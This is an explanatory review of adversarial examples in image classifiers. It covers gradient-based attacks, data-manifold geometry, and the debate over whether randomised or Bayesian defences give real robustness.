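# Adversarial vulnerability, the geometry of data manifolds and randomised defences

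## Adversarial examples, data manifolds and randomised classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have usually studied it in image classifiers since. A change too faint for a person to notice can make an accurate network label a photograph of a cat as a truck, often with high confidence.

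Researchers still disagree about why this happens. One geometric explanation is that real photographs occupy a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and training leaves a network unconstrained in the directions that lead out of it. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) concluded from this, in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, that if many networks agree on real data and differ elsewhere, averaging over them might cancel the weaknesses that an attacker uses. This is one of several randomised defences, and researchers disagree about whether randomness helps against an attacker who expects it.

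### Attacks and robust accuracy

A classifier maps a point $x$ in $\mathbb{R}^n$ to one of $K$ labels. For an image, the $n$ numbers are the brightness of each pixel in each colour, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network with weights $\theta$ computes a probability for each label and returns the most probable label. Given an input $x$ with true label $y$, an attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ such that the classifier mislabels $x+\delta$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

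The norm determines which perturbations a budget allows. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel by a little. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale) and 0.5 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations with a much greater Euclidean length. Changing all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74.

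Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can search the whole region around an image, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the result is an upper bound, because an undiscovered attack might make the classifier mislabel more inputs.

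An ordinary network has essentially no robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues tested one that labelled 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0% under attack at 8/255. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, makes networks much more robust but somewhat lowers their accuracy on clean images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores such models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ budget. The most robust had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best undefended classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images.

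The attacker in these tests has white-box access, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as full access to the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence is random, the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the particular draw the defender will make.

Knowing the weights lets the attacker compute gradients. Training lowers a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, by adjusting $\theta$; an attack raises the same loss by adjusting $x$ while $\theta$ stays fixed. For a small perturbation, $L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta,x,y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$. Within an ℓ∞ budget, the choice of $\delta$ that makes the last term largest moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.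 That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). One of the networks they attacked mislabelled 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

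FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation that may fail before the step reaches the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi$ projects any point that leaves the ball $B_\epsilon(x)$ of permitted inputs back to the nearest permitted point. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Attackers usually run PGD from several random starting points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack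 that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD remains the standard benchmark attack.

### The data manifold

Suppose the inputs are points in the plane and all real data lie on the horizontal axis, with class A to the right of the origin and class B to the left. The axis is the data manifold, the surface that contains the data. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because one number locates a point on it. The ambient dimension is 2, the number of input coordinates, and the codimension is the difference between the two, which is 1. Left and right are tangential (on-manifold) directions, and up and down are normal (off-manifold) directions.

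Consider a family of classifiers that compute the score $x_1 + c\,x_2$ and answer A when it is positive. On the axis, $x_2 = 0$ and the score is just $x_1$, so every value of $c$ gives perfect accuracy, and no amount of data from the axis favours one value over another. But $c$ strongly affects how far an attacker has to move a point to change its label. With $c = 0$, the attacker has to move the point $(1, 0)$ one unit to the left. With $c = 10$, moving it down by slightly more than 0.1 is enough.

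In general the data manifold is a curved surface of dimension $d$ inside $\mathbb{R}^n$, with $d$ independent tangential directions and $n-d$ normal ones at each point. A tangential change to a photograph of a cat might brighten the scene and leave another plausible photograph, while a normal change produces a pixel pattern that a camera would be unlikely to record. Images are assumed to lie on or near such a surface, and Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* that this assumption is controversial. In its favour, they note that small changes in contrast or brightness connect each image to close neighbours, and that pixels drawn at random almost never form a picture.

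A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so its ambient dimension is 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the photographs in a single class have a dimension of only about 10 by one method and about 20 by another. The lower estimate is a participation ratio, $(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2 / \sum_j \lambda_j^2$, where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the data along its principal axes. It counts the axes that carry much of the variance. The higher estimate comes from comparing each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more nearly equal as the dimension rises, because volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions.

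Other estimates of intrinsic dimension are similar but don't agree closely. Pope and colleagues estimate 13 to 26 for the whole of CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they use, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, which has 150,528 coordinates per image. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, get about 16 to 34 for CIFAR-10's birds and cats, depending on the estimator.

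All of these estimates could be much too low. Neighbour-based methods need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, and with too few they underestimate it. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. Close to the manifold, the model's corrections point straight back along the normal directions, so counting those directions gives the codimension. On artificial images with exactly 100 degrees of freedom, this method gave estimates of 98 and 100, while neighbour-based estimates fell between 34 and 40. On handwritten digits it gave between 66 and 152 depending on the digit, compared with 13 to 14 from neighbour-based methods. The figure of "about 20" for a CIFAR-10 class is therefore only an order-of-magnitude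 estimate. Even if the true dimension were ten times higher, there would still be more than 2,800 normal directions at every image.

### Where randomness can enter

A defender can randomise the weights by drawing a network from a probability distribution over weights, or randomise the input by adding noise or applying a random transformation before classifying. The defender can also train several models separately and choose among them at random. In each case the defender must still decide how to use the draws, and much of the later argument depends on that decision.

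The defender can average by making many draws, averaging the outputs and reporting the label with the highest average. In the limit of many draws, the prediction becomes deterministic. Alternatively, the defender can sample by making a single draw for each query and reporting the resulting label. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, study the choice between averaging and sampling for a fixed collection of models. Much of sampling's appeal is that it runs only one model on each input, while averaging runs them all.

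With single draws the notion of an adversarial example changes. The same altered input may get the right label on one query and the wrong one on the next, as *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) observes, so an attack succeeds only with some probability. Dbouk and Shanbhag accordingly define the adversarial risk of a random classifier $f$ as

$$\eta(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \Pr_f\big(f(x+\delta) \ne y\big)\Big]$$

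and robust accuracy is one minus this quantity. The order of operations matters here. The maximum stands outside the probability, so the attacker must commit to a perturbation before the defender draws.

The classifiers in the plane show how much averaging and random sampling can differ. Suppose one has $c = 10$ and the other $c = -10$, and the attacker moves $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -0.11)$. The scores are now −0.1 and 2.1, so the first classifier is wrong and the second is right. Their average score is still 1, so the averaged classifier is correct. A defender who picks one of the two at random is wrong half the time, whereas one who used only the first would always be wrong on this input. Averaging removes the weakness in the vertical direction completely, but only because the two classifiers' weaknesses are exact opposites. If both had $c = 10$, neither averaging nor sampling would help.

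A finite number of draws can also turn a sampling defence into a deterministic one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a procedure in which the defender draws $t$ sets of random numbers in advance, keeps them fixed for every input, and takes the majority vote of the resulting $t$ classifiers. The number of draws needed for the paper's guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations available to the attacker.

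### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The designer chooses a prior $p(w)$, which expresses how plausible each setting $w$ is before seeing the data. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ measures how well a network with those weights fits the training data $D$. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, $p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$. To classify an input, the user draws weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ from the posterior, runs the $m$ networks and averages their outputs, so a BNN in normal use is an averaging classifier. Standard training corresponds to keeping only the setting at the posterior's peak.

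Nobody can compute the posterior of a neural network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from it by simulating a particle whose position represents the network's weights. The particle moves over a landscape whose valleys are the probable settings, and HMC gives it repeated random pushes and records where it goes. If the simulation runs for long enough, the recorded positions follow the true posterior. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, call HMC the gold standard and put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights, although Carbone and colleagues ran it on a network with about 1.8 million. Modern image classifiers generally have far more weights than either figure.

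Variational inference (VI) replaces the simulation with an optimisation. The designer picks a simple family of distributions, for instance an independent bell curve for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Sampling from that member takes little compute, and the method scales to large networks. However, the true posterior almost never belongs to the simple family, so the ensemble that VI produces may differ from the one described in a theorem about the posterior.

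### Gradient masking and attacks on random classifiers

FGSM and PGD can fail to find nearby adversarial examples, even when they exist, if the gradient is zero, numerically unstable or very noisy. This is called gradient masking, and a defence that causes it looks strong until someone tries a different attack. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

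They also list results that most likely indicate a flaw in the attack: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random guessing within the perturbation budget finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss, or an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation sometimes fails.

Randomised classifiers are prone to a particular form of masking, because the gradient from a single draw may say little about the next draw. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Its original purpose was to make images that stay adversarial when a camera sees them from different angles. Against a classifier $f$ that first applies a random transformation $t$ to its input, the attacker works with the average output $\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))]$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

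$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

so at each step the attacker makes a batch of draws, computes a gradient for each and follows the mean. The same recipe works when the randomness sits in the weights.

Feng and colleagues argue that an attacker using EOT against a Bayesian network should raise the loss of the averaged prediction. Some evaluations, including the one by Carbone and colleagues, instead average the gradients of the separate losses, which raises the average loss. This attack is weaker for the usual convex losses. With these, the average loss is at least as large as the loss of the averaged prediction, so an attacker can raise it by making a few of the sampled networks very wrong while the averaged prediction still gives the correct label.

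### The two questions

Possible explanations for why accurate classifiers are so vulnerable to adversarial examples include the freedom that classifiers have off the data manifold after training, high dimension in itself, and the kind of regularity that networks learn from data. ASECOND question is whether the correct explanation gives a defender any reason to randomise.

That second question comes from the closing remarks of Carbone and colleagues. They had proved that averaging over the posterior makes the expected gradient of the loss vanish in an idealised limit of unlimited data and very large networks. They concluded from the link to geometry in their proof that "principled randomisation might be an effective way to provide robustness" in high dimensions. They did not claim that only the Bayesian posterior could provide this robustness, and they hoped that others would find ways to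 achieve it with less computation.

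## The view that attacks exploit directions off the data manifold

### Thin data and free parameters

The geometric argument behind the 2020 proposal predates the theorem. In *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, who later worked with Carbone on the proof, argued that the same property of real data that lets complex classifiers succeed in high dimensions also makes them vulnerable.

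Their argument starts from the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes. They call a classifier locally complex at a point if the number of independent linear equations needed to describe the boundary near that point is proportional to $N$, the number of input coordinates. Most modern networks cut the input space into a vast number of flat-sided cells, so they are locally complex at very many points. A linear classifier is not locally complex anywhere, because one equation describes its whole boundary.

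If real data could vary in every direction around such a point, each of the roughly $N$ directions would give a new example another chance to land on the wrong side of the boundary. If that chance were only 0.1% per direction, and the directions were independent, a new example with CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates would cross the boundary about 95% of the time. Because complex classifiers do well on new examples, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti conclude that real data must lie on or near a set of much lower dimension $M$. This would also explain why a few million images are enough for training, even though learning an arbitrary smooth function of thousands of variables would take an astronomical number.

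But if the data are this thin, they constrain the classifier only on a thin set. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti illustrate this with logistic regression, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, a hyperplane. A hyperplane in $N$ dimensions has $N$ adjustable parameters. If the data fill only an $M$-dimensional flat subspace, they fix only the $M$ parameters that determine where the hyperplane cuts that subspace. The data do not constrain the other $N-M$ parameters, which set the angles at which the hyperplane leaves the subspace, just as they did not constrain $c$ in the earlier example of classifiers in the plane.

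These angles determine how far an attacker has to move. Split the classifier's weight vector into a part $w_\parallel$ along the data subspace and a part $w_\perp$ at right angles to it. If a data point is a distance $D$ from the boundary when measured within the subspace, its actual distance from the boundary is

$$D \cdot \frac{\|w_\parallel\|}{\sqrt{\|w_\parallel\|^2 + \|w_\perp\|^2}}$$

Bortolussi and Sanguinetti assume that the free parameters take essentially random values, so a small distance to the boundary becomes almost certain as $N-M$ grows. For example, if the weight vector points in a random direction in the space spanned by the class-separating direction and the $N-M$ normal directions, the fraction above is typically about $1/\sqrt{N-M+1}$. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates and an intrinsic dimension of 20, the boundary would be about 55 times closer than it is when measured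 within the data manifold.

They offer this as intuition, not proof, and some steps are shaky. The first holds only if the chance of crossing the boundary in each direction stays fixed as $N$ grows, but training might push the boundary further away. The assumption that the free parameters are random is more doubtful. In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it has no normal component if the inputs have none. Training therefore leaves $w_\perp$ at its starting value. If the weights start at zero, $w_\perp$ stays there and the boundary does not tilt. A penalty on large weights would also shrink $w_\perp$ to zero.

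The assumption is safer for neural networks, because their training starts from random weights of appreciable size. If the data lie exactly in a flat subspace, the first-layer weights in the normal directions keep those random values unless the designer penalises large weights. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites two theoretical papers showing that, with enough redundant dimensions, an adversarial perturbation can be arbitrarily small.

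### Tilted boundaries

Real data usually vary a little even in their thinnest directions. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, worked out what this does to a linear classifier. Let $\theta$ be the angle by which the boundary's weight vector leans towards some direction $z$. If the data have no variance along $z$, then any lean short of 90 degrees leaves every label unchanged. If the data follow a normal distribution with variance $v_z$ along $z$ and $v$ along the original direction, the share of examples whose label changes as the lean goes from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ is

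$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta\right)\right]_{\theta_1}^{\theta_2}$$

When $v_z$ is a millionth of $v$, increasing the angle from 9 to 81 degrees brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical example but changes only 0.2% of the labels. The change is therefore almost impossible to detect from accuracy on ordinary data.

Tanay and Griffin then measured the lean in support vector machines, linear classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST collection of digit images. They measured it as the angle from a classifier that puts its boundary halfway between the average 3 and the average 7, which they treat as the least vulnerable choice. The angle was about 4 degrees with strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on fitting individual examples closely) and about 83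 degrees with weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With weak regularisation, the classifier relied mostly on directions in which the digits vary little, and it overfitted, with training error approaching zero while test error rose.

However, the boundary never leaned towards directions in which the digits do not vary at all, because such directions can't help to fit the data. So the data produced the lean in this experiment, whereas Bortolussi and Sanguinetti's argument would make it a random leftover from the start of training. This matters to a defender who wants to average over many networks, because leans cancel only if they differ between networks. If a particular lean helps to fit the training data, every network may acquire it.

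A common preprocessing step, rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction, produced an extreme case. The classifier trained on the rescaled data got only 1.5% of the test digits wrong, but a perturbation of length around $10^{-18}$ was enough to change its answer. Rescaling had magnified directions in which the data had almost no variance, and the classifier relied heavily on them.

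Tanay and Griffin also enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplied the number of coordinates by about 50 without making the digits more varied. The error rate stayed at 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool the classifier were no less visible. Extra dimensions alone apparently don't make a linear classifier more vulnerable, but the experiment is not a pure test of this because Tanay and Griffin had added slight random noise to every pixel. The noise gave the data some variance in every direction, which discouraged the boundary from leaning.

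They conjectured that a curved version of the same tilt affects deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing this tilt.

### What codimension does to a defence

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) proves theorems about the role of spare dimensions in adversarial vulnerability. In its model, each class has its own manifold of dimension $k$ in a $d$-dimensional input space, so the number of spare dimensions, or codimension, is $d-k$. The tube $\mathcal{M}^\epsilon$ around the data manifold $\mathcal{M}$ contains every point within $\epsilon$ of $\mathcal{M}$, and a classifier is robust if it labels the whole tube correctly. The tube has dimension $d$ even if the manifold has only a few dimensions.

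The best possible boundary, called the decision axis, consists of the points that are equally far from two classes. Its smallest distance from the data, $\rho$, limits the perturbation budget that any classifier can withstand. The decision axis depends on the norm. For two concentric spheres, the boundary that is best for ℓ∞ attacks is closer to the data in ℓ2 distance than the one that is best for ℓ2 attacks, by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{d}$, so no single boundary is best against both kinds of attack.

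Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's sampling theorems compare two learners. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. The other learner, an idealised version of adversarial training, guarantees the right label only within a distance $\rho$ of each training example. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance from any point of the manifold to its closest training example. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels the whole tube correctly if $\delta \le 2(\rho-\epsilon)$, while the idealised learner needs $\delta \le \rho-\epsilon$. These spacings differ only by a factor of two, but the number of examples required grows as $(1/\delta)^k$, where $k$ is the manifold's dimension. For two parallel $k$-dimensional planes, they prove that the idealised learner needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many examples, or about a thousand times as many when $k$ is 20.

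A further theorem shows why protecting a ball around each training example fails as codimension grows. Let $X$ be the training set and $X^\epsilon$ the union of balls of radius $\epsilon$ around its points. In the ℓ2 norm, and for tubes narrow enough not to run into themselves, the share of the tube that the balls cover is at most of order

$$\frac{|X|\,\epsilon^k}{V}\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}$$

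where $|X|$ is the number of training examples and $V$ is the manifold's $k$-dimensional volume. The bound goes to zero as $d-k$ grows with the training set fixed. This happens because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. Almost every point in the tube is therefore nearly $\epsilon$ away from the manifold. Such a point lies within $\epsilon$ of a training example only if it is almost directly above one, and most points are above the gaps between examples.

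One of their synthetic datasets consists of two parallel squares with sides of length 20, set 2 apart, with 450 training examples on a regular grid. Balls of radius 1 around these examples cover both squares completely. But by the exact form of the bound, they cover at most 3.5% of the surrounding tube at codimension 100, and 0.7% at codimension 500.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adversarially trained networks on the squares with a budget of 1. They still found adversarial examples within that budget, and smaller perturbations were enough at higher codimension. Increasing the training set to 1,682 and then 6,498 examples helped, but these networks never matched a nearest-neighbour classifier that used 450 examples. On a second dataset, two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, the robustness of ordinarily trained networks fell steadily as codimension rose.

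The nearest-neighbour results are less impressive than they sound. On the circles, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the nearest-neighbour classifier on attacks built against the networks, which is an easier test than facing attacks designed for it. An attack they designed for nearest neighbours on MNIST succeeded. The theorem about balls also leaves open what a real network does outside them. The idealised learner may do anything there, but a real network extrapolates in some regular way, which may or may not be correct.

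They also measured the direction of FGSM perturbations on the circles and found that between 88% and 97%, depending on codimension, were within 10 degrees of the normal space. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the radial direction, which leads from one circle to the other, is normal to the circles. A perturbation straight towards the other class would therefore count as off-manifold. At codimension 500, over 99.9% of random directions would also be within 10 degrees of the normal space. The steady loss of robustness as codimension rises supports their view better.

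### The dimpled manifold

These arguments describe where a boundary can go but explain little about how training puts it there. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training moves the boundary in two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, the boundary moves towards the data manifold until it lies almost flat against the manifold. In the second, slower phase, the boundary develops shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side.

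They picture a sheet of metal above a table on which red and blue examples lie. Training pushes the sheet down over the red examples, which are on the wrong side of it, and leaves it alone over the blue ones. If the sheet starts below the table, training pushes it up at the blue examples. Either way, most of the pushes are towards the table, so the sheet ends up close to it everywhere. Training also makes the network's output change steeply in the direction perpendicular to the table, because a shallow dimple is then enough to classify an example confidently.

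On this account, an attacker only has to move an example a short way up or down to cross the sheet. The perturbation looks like noise because it is roughly perpendicular to the direction towards real examples of the other class. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, which forces the sheet to bend more sharply between neighbouring examples and may reduce accuracy.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on a line in the plane and on a plane in three dimensions. They couldn't draw the boundary for photographs, so they tracked its average distance from CIFAR-10 test images while a large network trained. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fluctuated with no further decline. This result fits the model but is a weak test of it, because the distance was already small before training began.

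### How much of the gradient lies off the manifold

If attacks exploit off-manifold directions, the gradient an attacker follows should point mostly off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues tested this by approximating the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. They then split each adversarial perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it.

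In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used a cruder approximation, the flat subspace spanned by the data's leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance). They measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lies inside this subspace and called the rest "leaking".

Even a random direction in input space would be mostly off the manifold. The table therefore compares the measured shares with the share expected for a random direction, which is the dimension of the approximate manifold divided by the number of input coordinates. The shares for Shamir and colleagues are approximate conversions from their average length ratios.

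| Study and data | Approximate manifold | Measured share along it | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir and colleagues, MNIST | 16 dimensions | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Shamir and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 128 dimensions | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Shamir and colleagues, ImageNet | 3,584 dimensions | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 300 components | 4.0% and 5.6% (two networks) | 9.8% |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 800 components | 27.3% and 35.2% (two networks) | 26.0% |
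| Li and colleagues, ImageNet | 400 components | 1.1% to 2.1% (four ordinary networks) | under 0.3% |

Most of the gradient does lie off the manifold in nearly every case, and attackers can exploit this. Shamir and colleagues found that PGD needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted PGD when limited to off-manifold directions, but roughly four to six times as long when limited to on-manifold directions.

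But the networks' gradients are not consistently more off-manifold than random directions. They are somewhat more off-manifold than a random direction on CIFAR-10, and less off-manifold than one on MNIST and ImageNet. This fits poorly with the dimpled manifold model, in which networks develop steep gradients perpendicular to the data. It is closer to Bortolussi and Sanguinetti's assumption that behaviour off the manifold is more or less random.

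The CIFAR-10 rows also count against pure randomness. The components ranked 301 to 800 contain only about 2.6% of the data's variance. A random direction would have 16% of its squared length in those components, but the figures for the two networks were 23% and 30%. The networks relied disproportionately on directions of small but real variance, as Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines did.

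The other is that adversarial examples often transfer, so an input made to fool one network also fools others trained separately. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti think their argument explains this, because every network will have large random weights in many normal directions. However, two independent random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a perturbation that follows one network's random weights would barely affect another. Transfer suggests that networks share some of their off-manifold behaviour. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main problem their model leaves open.

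Li and colleagues also tested whether leaking predicts vulnerability. Across eight ImageNet models, the square root of the on-manifold share (with 400 components) explained 94% of the variation in the average perturbation needed to fool them. The inverse of the gradient's length explained 90%, so the gradient's direction was only a slightly better predictor than its length. Both figures are weak evidence, because there were only eight models and two of them were adversarially trained and far more robust than most of the others. With 6,351 components, the square root of the on-manifold share explained only 32% of the variation.

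Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at the adversarial inputs themselves. They measured how quickly other data points accumulate as one moves away from an input. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a data point lies within a distance $r$, the local intrinsic dimension is

$$\lim_{r\to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

For data spread evenly over an $m$-dimensional surface, $F(r)$ grows as $r^m$ and the formula gives $m$. Ma and colleagues expected a higher value for an adversarial input, because an attacker can change every coordinate and the input's neighbours will probably come from several parts of the data. They estimated this value from the distances to nearest neighbours, in both input space and the networks' internal layers. Adversarial inputs scored significantly higher than normal ones, especially in the deeper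 layers. A detector built on these scores generally outperformed earlier ones on five attacks and three datasets.

The result doesn't establish that the inputs are off the manifold. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti interpret high local dimension as a sign that the manifold folds back close to itself, which would put examples of different classes near each other. The measure is also an unreliable detector. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that it was ineffective against adversarial examples made with a different network.

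### Why reducing the dimension has not solved the problem

According to Haldar and colleagues, studies that projected images onto their leading principal components before classifying them did not find the robustness this view predicts. If spare dimensions cause the vulnerability, removing them should eliminate it. The projection removes them by discarding any change to an image outside the leading components, so such a change cannot affect the classification.

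Li and colleagues had partial success with a variant that projected only the training images. For one CIFAR-10 network, training on 300 components raised the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to make it misclassify an image from 0.090 to 0.256. Adding noise to some of the removed components during training raised it further, to 0.308. The error rate on clean images also rose, from 5.9% to 11.7% and then to 16.5%. So the low-variance components helped the network classify ordinary images, but also exposed it to attack.

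With the added noise, 94% of the gradient's squared length was inside the 300-component subspace, so the gradient had almost stopped leaking out of it. The network was still less than half as robust as an adversarially trained one, which took an average perturbation of 0.664 to fool even though only 42% of its gradient was inside the subspace. If a network whose gradient is so rarely off the manifold remains this vulnerable, off-manifold gradients can't be the whole explanation. A supporter of the geometric view could reply that lower estimates put CIFAR-10 at about 20 dimensions, so a 300-component subspace still contains hundreds of directions normal to the manifold. That reply is hard to test, because projecting onto fewer components removes more of the information the classifier needs.

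Haldar and colleagues have a different explanation. They define on-manifold directions as those in which the data vary a lot, and off-manifold directions as those in which the data vary little but may still carry information about the class. Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak distinguishes birds from insects in these cases. A classifier that has learned to use wing length but has not yet learned to use the beak properly may label all its training examples correctly and still have a decision boundary that passes very close to some of them.

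Gradient descent is slow to learn features like the beak because it uses a single step size for every direction. The step has to be small enough not to overshoot in directions of high variance, where the loss curves most sharply, and this makes it much too small for directions of low variance. Haldar and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to learn the off-manifold weights grows as $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$, where $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the spreads of the data in the on-manifold and off-manifold directions. A feature with a hundredth of the spread would take around 10,000 times as many steps. If the classes overlap in the on-manifold directions, the loss falls quickly to a low level and then improves very slowly, so training looks finished while the off-manifold weights are still being learned.

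This would explain why dimension reduction fails, since removing useless directions doesn't affect the useful ones that the network learns slowly. It would also explain why adversarial training helps, as the perturbed examples spread the data out in low-variance directions, which speeds up learning there. But the proofs cover only logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, on data spread evenly over two boxes.

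Haldar and colleagues kept training networks on clean images long after the loss had reached nearly zero, and the networks' robustness kept rising. It rose faster with a second-order method, which adapts the step size to the curvature in each direction. After up to 1,000 epochs with this method, a network on MNIST had about 80% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, compared with 3.5% for ordinary training in an earlier study. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs with a standard optimiser gave about 60% at 8/255. They cite 47% for an adversarially trained network under PGD, so training only on clean images appeared to produce a more robust network than adversarial training.

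I expect such a large gain is at least partly due to gradient masking. The main experiments use only PGD, and a network that trains for thousands of epochs after its loss has reached zero tends to become extremely confident. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input can then become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD without a gradient to follow.

AutoAttack would be a better test, because one of its four attacks uses no gradients. The 60% figure is only an upper bound, and a loose one if gradients are masked.

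Other evidence counts against this explanation. Li and colleagues found that, in two CIFAR-10 networks, leaking was lowest after the first epoch of training and then grew as the networks came to depend more on low-variance directions. They attribute the vulnerability to this dependence, whereas Haldar and colleagues attribute it to the network's failure to learn those directions fully. The two results may be compatible, because both of Li and colleagues' architectures normally include batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal signals during training, and Haldar and colleagues found that long training did not make networks with batch normalisation more robust. Many modern image classifiers use batch normalisation, so long training would not protect them even if Haldar and colleagues' explanation is correct.

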